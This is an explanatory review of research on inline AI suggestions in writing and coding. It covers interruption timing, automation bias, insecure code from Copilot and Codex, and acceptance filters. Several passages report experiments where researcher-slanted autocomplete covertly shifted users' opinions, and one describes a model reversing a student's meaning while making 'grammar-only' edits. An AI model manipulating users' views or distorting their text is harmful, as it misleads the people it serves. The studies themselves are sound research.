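*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in reading time in a more controlled setting, and also measured how long the whole task took. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of an AI assistant for each. One version responded only to requests. The other two could also send messages and edit the code without being asked, and one of these used a moving cursor and a status bubble to show what the AI was doing.

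Students took 34.5 seconds to interpret each response from the assistant that waited for requests, but less than 20 seconds with either of the other two. Yet they didn't finish their programs significantly sooner with those two, and they felt more disrupted. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 with the assistant that waited, 4.6 with the one that acted unannounced, and 3.8 with the one that showed its activity. The visible cursor may have helped, but the difference between the last two ratings wasn't statistically significant.

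The two assistants took the initiative 398 times. Students made use of 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Because the assistants reacted to several kinds of event, Pu and colleagues could compare them:

- Students engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a change to several lines and 67% of those that followed running the program.
- They ignored about half of the interventions that followed a finished block of code. Many of these messages just acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else.
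- Comments were a mixed signal. Students engaged with 69% of the interventions that followed one, but some had written the comment as a note to themselves and didn't want an answer.
- Long pauses were a poor signal. Students said that when they stopped typing for a while, they were often thinking hard, and they preferred to ask for help once they had failed to solve the problem themselves.

The finished blocks show that a task boundary isn't always a good moment for a suggestion, since the assistant had nothing useful to add there. The finding about pauses doesn't contradict the trial of delays. Waiting one second avoids interrupting someone mid-word, but it's hard to tell from a long silence whether she wants help.

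### How often is too often?

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these experiments, suggests that people may tolerate interruptions during pauses if they are easy to ignore. Its 65 participants, all students, coded for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made unrequested suggestions, in random order. The suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries, which students could open or leave closed. The standard version of the second assistant waited until a student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, but it responded immediately if the student's program produced an error.

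Students passed an estimated 12–18% more of the tests for their programs with an assistant that made unrequested suggestions than with an ordinary one that waited for questions. But only the assistant that made suggestions could see the student's code. One student complained that the ordinary assistant was useless because "it didn't have any of the context". An assistant that could see the code but waited for questions might have done just as well.

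The comparison between versions of the assistant is more informative about fatigue. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of three versions. Two waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and one of these could also preview its changes in the code. The third waited at least five seconds. Among students given the 20-second version without previews, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant, compared with 80% for the version with previews. Only 47% preferred the five-second version, and many called it distracting or annoying.

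Students who got more frequent suggestions opened more of them (9.5 per task, compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1, compared with 3.1). This looks like wasted attention rather than override fatigue, since they were still opening the suggestions. Neither difference was statistically significant, and 20 minutes may be too short to form a habit of dismissing suggestions unread. The frequent version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and left out some of the instructions that guided their content, so students may have disliked the quantity or quality of the suggestions as much as the timing.

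Even so, students passed about 12% more tests with the more frequent suggestions than with the ordinary assistant. About half of them rejected an assistant that seemed to improve their results, whereas phone keyboard users liked suggestions that slowed them down. The students had to put up with the assistant for a 20-minute experiment, but at work they could switch it off and lose the useful suggestions too. Several asked for a compromise, such as a setting for how often suggestions appear or a way to turn them on only when they want them.

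## Why do people accept suggestions that are wrong?

People seem to accept wrong suggestions mainly because checking takes effort and the assistant is usually right. They may never find the resulting mistakes in their work, whereas someone who dismisses too many suggestions loses a few useful ones. In an experiment with a grammar checker, even strong writers missed errors they would probably have caught on their own. The evidence on code is more mixed, partly because programmers overlook many of the same security flaws when they work without an assistant.

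### Following bad advice and relying on silence

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security holes, takes this distinction from older research on automation.

In October 2005, a New York Times review of Stephen Colbert's new comedy show changed his word "truthiness" to "trustiness", which was the first correction Microsoft Word offered (Oxford University Press, 2007). Someone at the paper probably accepted the suggestion, which would be an error of commission.

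As an example of omission, suppose a manager writes "Go ahead with the complete role-out" in a letter when she means "roll-out". A simple spelling checker won't underline "role" because it is a real word. If she takes the lack of an underline to mean there is no mistake, she will send the letter with the error in it.

Code completion blurs the distinction between following bad advice and failing to notice a problem. A suggested function may be wrong only because it lacks a safety check. The programmer who accepts it is following bad advice, but to catch the problem she has to notice that the check is missing.

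### Effort, trust and divided attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. They found that people become complacent about an automated task when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with it for attention. Inline suggestions tend to create these conditions because they appear while the user is working out what to write next.

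The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people accept wrong suggestions because they prefer mental shortcuts and may think the machine's judgement is better than their own. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

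Programmers give similar reasons. For *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 269 people, mostly professional developers, about next-edit suggestions. Only 29% said they always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, while 32% said they skimmed or rarely checked them. They also found that 38% accepted code without review to avoid typing something long or complex, and 55% accepted code because it looked clean. These figures are self-reported, so people may check less than they say.

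Skipping a check can be perfectly sensible, though. Suppose that checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds and always reveals a mistake if there is one. How often suggestions have to be wrong before checking saves time depends on what a missed mistake costs:

| Cost of a missed mistake | Checking saves time if more than this share of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds, because the program fails at once | 20% |
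| 5 minutes of debugging later | 1.3% |
| A working day, to repair a security hole | 0.014%, or 1 in 7,200 |

A programmer uses her time well if she accepts closing brackets unread but studies every line that handles passwords. But both kinds of suggestion appear in the same grey text, and her habit of accepting brackets unread may carry over to passwords.

Accepting one wrong suggestion doesn't prove automation bias. The evidence is stronger if people using a tool miss errors that similar people catch without it.

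### A grammar checker that misled good writers

In 2005, Dennis Galletta, a business school professor, and his colleagues published an experiment in which they asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for the other 28. The researchers used university admissions test scores to divide the students into stronger and weaker writers.

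The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five errors that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. Turning the checker on had a different effect on each:

| In the letter | Stronger writers | Weaker writers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Did slightly better | Did much better, and caught up with the stronger writers |
| Errors that Word missed | Left nearly twice as many, and did no better than the weaker writers | Did somewhat worse |
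| Correct passages that Word flagged | Did much worse | Did much worse |

The false alarms could lead people to make several wrong changes in a row. In the sentence "Multiple regression was run", Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted, Word then suggested changing "was" to "were". The final sentence was grammatical but described several analyses instead of one.

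The San Mateo Daily Journal gives error counts for 33 undergraduates, probably about half of the published experiment's sample. Without the checker, stronger writers made an average of 5 errors and weaker writers 12.3. With it, they made 16 and 17. These counts can't use the same scoring as the published experiment, because its letter had only 15 possible errors. But they show the same pattern, with the stronger writers losing nearly all of their advantage.

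The researchers designed the letter so that half of Word's flags were wrong and Word missed half of the errors. A student who had learned from normal documents that Word was usually right would naturally do badly on it, so the result doesn't mean that a grammar checker makes ordinary letters worse.

The errors that Word missed are the best evidence of automation bias. Nothing on the screen misled the stronger writers about those errors, and similar students found more of them when the checker was off. Galletta thought people trusted the software too much. The ten underlined passages may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the letter. A warning about the checker's limits might reduce excessive trust, but it would do little to keep the underlines from distracting people.

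The error counts are certainly out of date, because current checkers use the surrounding words and would often catch "role-out". But they still miss errors. Even after training, the Gemma model in the earlier comparison of precision and recall failed to correct about 27% of errors. Only repeating the experiment with a current checker could show whether strong writers still search less carefully when it is on.

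### Early experiments on insecure code

Researchers began testing whether coding assistants make programs less secure in 2022, and the first two experiments seemed to disagree.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks related to security. They randomly assigned 33 of them to have access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. This table shows the share of people in each group whose solution was secure:

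| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on average they were more confident that their answers were secure. One participant couldn't remember a requirement for the encryption key and said, "I'll trust my AI for now".

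The samples were small. The figures for the signing task represent one person out of 33 and three out of 14. When the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Participants used Codex in a separate window, where they had to ask for code and copy it across, so the experiment tested requested help rather than inline suggestions.

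*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) tested inline suggestions. Students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and 58 completed code that the researchers could analyse. Half of them had suggestions from Codex. The researchers concluded that these students produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Of the bugs in the assisted group's code, 36% were in accepted suggestions and 63% were in code that people had written.

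That conclusion is about bugs per line, a measure that favours longer programs. Students with suggestions wrote 281 lines on average, compared with 248 for the others. Among functions that passed the basic tests, there were 2.24 severe bugs per function with suggestions and 2.14 without. The difference is still small, so the choice of measure doesn't change the conclusion much.

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one task in C, the language Sandoval and colleagues used. They found the clearest harm on tasks where the assistant offered a plausible but unsafe method, such as building a database command by joining pieces of text. An attacker can exploit this by typing commands into a form, and 36% of people with AI left their code open to this attack, compared with 7% of those without. In C, many dangerous mistakes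 involve managing memory, which students often get wrong even without AI.

### What if nobody notices the flaw?

Students may have little security experience, so it helps to look at professionals too. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 freelance developers. Each completed one Java task with Copilot, including its inline suggestions and chat, and a different task without AI. The researchers told the developers that their code would be evaluated for security.

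One task was to set up a secure connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The other task, getting permission to read a user's Gmail account, was harder. 91% of developers produced working code with Copilot and 45% without, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot allowed outdated security protocols or didn't specify which to use, as did 19 of the 22 without it. Nobody in either group made the program check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so another machine could impersonate the server.

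These results are worrying, but they are weak evidence of automation bias. A developer who doesn't know that a program should verify the name can't notice that a suggestion leaves out the check, however carefully she reads it. She would probably have made the same mistake writing the code herself. Since no one wrote fully secure code, the study could hardly have detected whether Copilot made doing so less likely.

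Copilot may have made developers slightly less aware of security flaws in their code. They recognised that their solution was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence is clearer that they didn't use the time Copilot saved to make the code secure.

Developers could still find such flaws by reviewing the code later, but few seem to look for them. Only 12% of the people Lyu and colleagues surveyed said they explicitly checked the security of next-edit suggestions.

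### Students who press Tab most

Hutchison and colleagues tried to measure attention to suggestions more directly. Their completion tool, Clover, occasionally showed students a line that was wrong for what they were doing, such as one that decreased a counter when the program needed to increase it. The students didn't know about these attention checks. They failed one if they accepted the line without immediately changing it.

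Students who pressed Tab more often tended to fail more of these checks, and the correlation was strong (0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to fail fewer, but this correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 students, only borderline significant.

The stronger correlation is partly built into the measure, because students fail a check by accepting the planted line. Suppose one student accepts 90% of good lines and 30% of planted ones, while another accepts 20% of each. Only the first student can tell good lines from planted ones, yet that student fails more checks. Comparing each student's acceptance rate for good lines with their rate for planted ones would be a better test of attention.

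Students who ran their programs more often spent less time looking at suggestions. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some of them accepted lines quickly and then ran the code to test the logic. Running the program would probably reveal a counter that goes the wrong way, but it wouldn't reveal most security holes, because insecure code usually works.

Attention to suggestions didn't clearly lead to better programs either. Students who failed more checks passed only slightly fewer of the tests for their finished programs (a correlation of −0.17). The correlation between looking longer and passing the tests was just as weak and, if anything, also negative. A long look can mean careful reading or confusion. Since nobody assigned students to read for longer, the study can't show that making them do so would help.

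### Can a tool make people check?

Warning people, the easiest remedy, doesn't seem to be enough. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 developers in advance that security mattered, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot.

Asking the assistant to review its own code worked better. After the experiment, the researchers reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified protocols and 42% of the missing name checks, but on the Gmail task it didn't mention three other missing protections. A product could run this review automatically, though this would add some waiting and reading time, which the researchers didn't measure. It could also lead to new errors of omission if developers assume the review found everything.

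Someone also has to act on the results. One developer asked Copilot to review his code, received several recommendations and finished the task without following them. Another asked it to double-check, and Copilot replaced code that trusted any server with a safe version. A required review is therefore more useful if it proposes a specific fix that the developer can accept or reject. (Copilot was using GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one might find more.)

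People also rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Deciding first would defeat the purpose of code completion, because a programmer who has already written the line no longer needs the suggestion. It suits proofreading much better. A grammar checker could hide its underlines until the writer has read the document once. That should help whether strong writers miss errors because they trust the checker or because the underlines distract them.

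Explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong advice, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the relevant documentation may therefore be more useful than a confident explanation of why the code is right.

Several other remedies are plausible, but the experiments above don't test them:

- **Attention checks.** Hutchison and colleagues used them only to measure behaviour, though they suggest giving students feedback on the results. This could work in a classroom. In real work, if 2% of suggestions are already wrong, replacing one in 20 with a planted mistake would raise the share to about 7%. Any mistake that the tool failed to remove afterwards could do real damage.
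- **Highlighting uncertain code.** This should help if the model is unsure where it is wrong. But models learn from existing code, so they may be confident about an outdated protocol because it is common. Users might then skip the code without a highlight, just as Galletta's students missed errors without an underline.
- **A delay before Tab works.** The average Copilot user in the 2022 data accepted 504 suggestions in four weeks, so a two-second delay would cost about 17 minutes over that time. That is a modest price if people use the delay to read, but many would probably just find it annoying.
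- **Smaller suggestions.** Clover showed only one line at a time to make suggestions easier to understand, but Hutchison and colleagues didn't compare this with longer suggestions. Single lines save less typing. They also don't help with a missing safety check, since every line on the screen may be correct.

The annotation experiment with 2,784 people points to a remedy with fewer drawbacks, which is to make wrong suggestions easier to correct. Letting programmers accept a completion word by word does this, because they can stop before the wrong part. Unlike a forced delay, it doesn't slow down people who want the whole suggestion.

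### Better suggestions may get less scrutiny

The same person can have opposite habits with different tools. She may dismiss grammar underlines because she is tired of overriding them, yet accept code completions without reading them because most have been right.

Raising the display threshold helps mainly with the first habit. A filter that predicts acceptance removes suggestions that users would probably reject. It keeps wrong suggestions that look convincing enough to accept, which are the ones that cause automation bias.

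More accurate suggestions could lead to more mistakes if people check them less carefully. Suppose that 10 of every 100 suggestions are wrong and a programmer catches 8 of them, so 2 end up in her code. A better model gets only 4 wrong, but if she has stopped reading carefully and catches just 1, 3 end up in her code. Leaving aside the time she saves by checking less, she would be better off only if she caught at least 3 of the 4.

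Lyu and colleagues argue that a run of good suggestions makes developers less vigilant. They report that an insecure edit at the end of such a run was accepted in 69% of cases, but this figure appears to come from test cases they ran on the tools, not from observing programmers. None of the coding experiments above varied the quality of the suggestions to test whether people check less carefully when suggestions are better. Researchers could test this by giving two groups assistants of different accuracy for several weeks, then planting the same few harmless mistakes in both assistants' suggestions and counting how many each group accepts.

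## Do suggestions change what people write and believe?

Suggestions change what people write even when nobody designs them to, often by making texts more predictable or more alike. Deliberately slanted suggestions can also shift people's opinions, apparently even when people accept none of them. Nobody has yet shown that unslanted suggestions shift opinions.

### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw grey suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

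People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the view its suggestions favoured, according to independent judges who rated their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

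In this experiment, the researchers asked people about their original opinion only after the task, when the assistant might already have influenced the answer. They also couldn't tell whether writing with the assistant mattered or whether reading the same arguments would have been enough to change people's opinions.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, addressed both gaps. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues, including Jakesch, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and registered their plans in advance.

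*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another could press Tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

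On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people with the slanted autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. The average would shift that much if nearly half of them moved one step, for example from 3 ("not sure") to 4.

Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, which suggests that writing with the assistant influences people beyond the arguments themselves. But people read the list before they started writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so repetition or timing could also explain the difference.

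In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, unlike those who wrote without it.

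About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

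### Can a rejected suggestion still persuade?

About 30% of the people with autocomplete in these experiments accepted no suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This is the most important result for anyone designing an assistant, but it calls for caution. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, and that exposure "may be enough". The first phrase could describe an average over everyone, which can shift even if these people's opinions didn't. If the 30% hadn't moved at all, though, the others would have had to move about 0.7 points to produce the overall result.

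The people who accepted no suggestions also weren't a random group. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position. Comparing them with people who wrote alone would therefore tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. They replayed each session, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

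In the interviews, people described switching from working out what they thought to deciding whether they agreed with the suggested text. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Two people disagreed with their suggestions and kept their own opinions, but they wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

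In a study by Bhat and colleagues, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time considering suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in someone's essay. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

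These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues what is already on the page. Someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

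The interviews also help reconcile two of Williams-Ceci's findings. If people can absorb a suggestion and put it in their own words, writing with the assistant could influence them more than reading a list, even if they never press Tab. The experiments don't establish why opinions shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

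### Without a deliberate slant

Ordinary predictive text favours common words. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested how this affects simple descriptions. They asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a phone-style keyboard that showed three suggested words always, never, or only when the model was fairly confident. They counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer could see suggestions.

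| Suggestions shown | Words per caption | Unpredictable words | Share of words that were predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 | 57% |
| Always | 13.9 | 5.6 | 61% |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when they were shown suggestions. Arnold and colleagues suspect this happened in two ways. A writer might choose the suggested "man" where she would otherwise have written "baseball player". Or she might be about to type "green tennis court", see "tennis" on the suggestion bar, and skip "green".

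The confident version (middle row) would show suggestions only about half the time, yet it had roughly three-quarters of the effect on unpredictable words. Raising the display threshold may therefore do little to protect a writer's word choice, because the suggestions still shown are the most predictable ones.

The suggestions had benefits too. People left typos in far fewer captions when they had suggestions, and they overwhelmingly preferred having them. These benefits may justify losing a word like "green" from a photo caption. Arnold and colleagues warn against assuming that commercial keyboards have effects of the same kind and size.

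### Whose English?

What counts as predictable depends on the text a model learned from. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them received inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had not been told to favour any culture.

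The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indian writers often kept typing to enter their own choice instead, but the suggestions still affected how they described it. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while essays written with suggestions tended towards family gatherings, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

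Suggestions made Indian and American essays more similar, raising the average on a standard similarity measure from 0.48 to 0.54. Indian writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, though both effects were small. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

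A separate test supports this. A simple program that classified leave emails by the writer's country was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the country. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change either, since suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

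The Indian writers accepted 25% of suggestions on an average task, compared with 19% for the Americans. But they also edited suggestions on more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted, so their higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the assistant served them better.

There is much less evidence about dialect and grammar checkers. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the essays through LanguageTool, an open-source checker, its spelling rules marked Indian names as errors, so they had to switch those rules off for a fair comparison. With the rules on, an Indian writer would see more false alarms than an American who made the same number of mistakes. Names aren't dialect, but a checker could also mark a normal Indian English word such as "prepone" (to move something earlier) as an error. Someone who accepts such corrections will gradually stop using words the checker doesn't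 recognize.

Language models asked to correct grammar can also change the meaning. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model instructed to make only grammar edits, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

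### Does the text still feel like the writer's own?

Most of the newest research on whether AI makes people's writing more alike concerns AI that writes or revises whole passages on request, so it is only indirect evidence about inline suggestions. In the largest study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI makes different writers seem more alike. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote three paragraphs about political issues. They also received an AI version of each paragraph, based on their own opinion with no added slant, and edited it until it reflected their view.

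Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI found these writers more confident and more extreme than the same people writing alone. The readers also judged the writers more similar to one another on 22 of 29 measures.

The evidence from students' essays is more mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) finds no sign that access to AI made essays more alike, even though AI-generated text was detectable in them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compares 6,875 essays and finds that AI made some features more uniform but increased the variety of perspectives. AI also reduced variety in the depth of argument, but increased it when the prompt was more specific. Users of autocomplete usually have no prompt to adjust, so this finding is of little help to them.

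People's sense of authorship is an unreliable guide to whether suggestions have influenced them. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything. One said he didn't think the assistant had influenced him, since he had chosen not to use some of its suggestions, but he was still choosing only among the ideas it showed him.

People seem to notice when AI writes most of the text. In a trial with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked while writing an essay. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. Light users felt much the same as people without AI. Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, the heavy users may have cared less about the essay to begin with. AI's contribution may be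 harder to notice with inline suggestions, because they arrive a few words at a time and the writer approves each one.

### Would this happen outside an experiment?

The evidence that suggestions change opinions comes from assistants that researchers deliberately slanted. It shows what a company or government could do with autocomplete, but not what today's products do. Studies of unslanted assistants found changes in wording, style and how writers came across, but didn't test whether the writers' opinions changed. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the persuasive effect may depend on an opinionated assistant. But even an unslanted model has to suggest some argument first, and if it usually suggests the same one, millions of people will see it.

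Another objection is that paid online participants want to finish quickly and have little reason to defend their views. Haste does seem to matter, since in the 2023 experiment the assistant's effect on the opinions people expressed in their posts was nearly twice as large among those who wrote for less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the effect was still clear in the slower group. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Someone writing to an employer or a newspaper would probably be more careful, though perhaps not someone replying to a post on a phone.

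How long the shift lasts is also uncertain. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the effect might fade within days or build up with daily use. There is little evidence for either possibility, and writing a single essay with autocomplete is a poor model of using it for years.

Every writing aid has some influence, and that isn't necessarily harmful. A thesaurus or a colleague's draft can change what someone says, and people are often glad of it. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees liked being reminded of misinformation and hate speech, topics he wouldn't have thought of himself. The case against autocomplete is stronger than the case against a thesaurus because the writer didn't ask for the idea, sees it while still forming her own, and usually doesn't notice its effect.

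### A cost that acceptance data can't show

Suppose a suggestion affects the writer whether or not she accepts it, and that she would give up v seconds to avoid this. In the earlier coding example, a suggestion was worth showing if its chance of acceptance was above 3.5 / 14, or 25%. The influence adds v to the cost of showing it, so the threshold becomes

(3.5 + v) / 14

If v is 3.5 seconds, the threshold doubles to 50%. If v is more than 10.5 seconds, the assistant should stay silent even when it is certain she would accept.

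The formula is easy to extend, but telemetry can't measure v. If a writer reads a suggestion, ignores it and then makes the same argument in her own words, the log records an ordinary rejection. Two suggestions that are equally likely to be accepted can also have very different values of v. For example, one might finish the word "unfortunately", while the other gives a reason to oppose the death penalty.

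A higher acceptance rate can even be a bad sign. Agarwal and colleagues found that people accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 16% in the last third. They think the suggestions improved because the model had more text to work with. But the rate would also rise if writers were starting to phrase things more like the assistant, and a system that learned from the rate would treat that change as success.

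Röttger and colleagues found a similar conflict between reducing distortion and giving writers text they prefer. They had a model generate several versions of a paragraph and automatically chose the one least likely to misrepresent how strongly the writer felt. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but it also made writers seem less clear and less confident. The share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that selected for writers' preferences would have kept the exaggeration.

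To measure the influence of suggestions, a company would have to switch them off at random for some users or documents and compare the results. It could compare wording using Arnold and colleagues' count of unpredictable words, which doesn't depend on which suggestions people accepted. To measure changes in opinion, it would have to survey users, preferably some weeks later.

Designers can also limit the influence of suggestions without measuring it. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving any that could change her topic or position to a sidebar. Under that rule, an assistant could complete "unfortu" at the cursor but would show nothing inline after "In my view".

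## How can a system learn from feedback when to stay silent?

Designers can write rules for some cases, such as showing nothing inline after "In my view", but not for every pause in every document. Companies therefore use records of which suggestions people accepted and rejected to predict when one will be unwelcome. This seems to work fairly well. Cursor and GitHub have both released models that make about a fifth fewer suggestions, apparently without reducing the number that users accept. But the records cover only suggestions that people saw, so a system can't learn that it has become too quiet unless it sometimes shows suggestions it would normally hide.

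### Copilot's early filter

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged and puts a small filter in front of it. Copilot had one by 2022. In *copilot internals*, the programmer thakkarparth007 describes finding it by taking apart Copilot's VS Code extension. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor.

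GitHub's extension used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.15, the extension didn't send a request to the language model, so the programmer saw no suggestion and GitHub saved the cost of producing one.

The weights came with the extension, so anyone could read them. An opening parenthesis just before the cursor added 0.93 to the total, and a closing one subtracted 1.00. With everything else equal, the odds are therefore about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis (e^1.93), so a score of 40% there becomes 9% after a closing one. This makes sense because code that ends in `(` is unfinished, while code that ends in `)` may be complete.

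Outsiders don't know what the score was supposed to predict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it was the chance of acceptance. If they are right, 15% was the minimum chance of acceptance for showing a suggestion. By Horvitz's formula, setting the minimum there meant counting the good of a wanted suggestion as nearly six times the harm of an unwanted one.

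Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a close copy of this filter and tested it with 34 developers for two weeks. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* reports an acceptance rate of 0.62% with the copy, compared with 1.42% without a filter. Both rates are very low, partly because the tool could now offer completions almost anywhere. A filter that also read the code around the cursor blocked about a third of requests and had an acceptance rate of 1.44%.

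The copy's result rests on only a few dozen acceptances, so it may be partly due to chance. Another possible reason is that the training data came from a period when the tool made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop. The filter then had to handle situations that were rare or absent in that data.

### A filter in two stages

*When to Show a Suggestion?* describes a more elaborate filter, trained on 2022 data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions in two weeks. It works as follows:

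1. When the programmer pauses, a first model estimates the chance of acceptance from her code and recent actions, before Copilot has produced anything.
2. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the system uses it. Someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, will probably reject the next one.
3. Otherwise, Copilot produces a suggestion, and a second model makes a new estimate that takes account of the suggestion's text and length and Copilot's own confidence in it.
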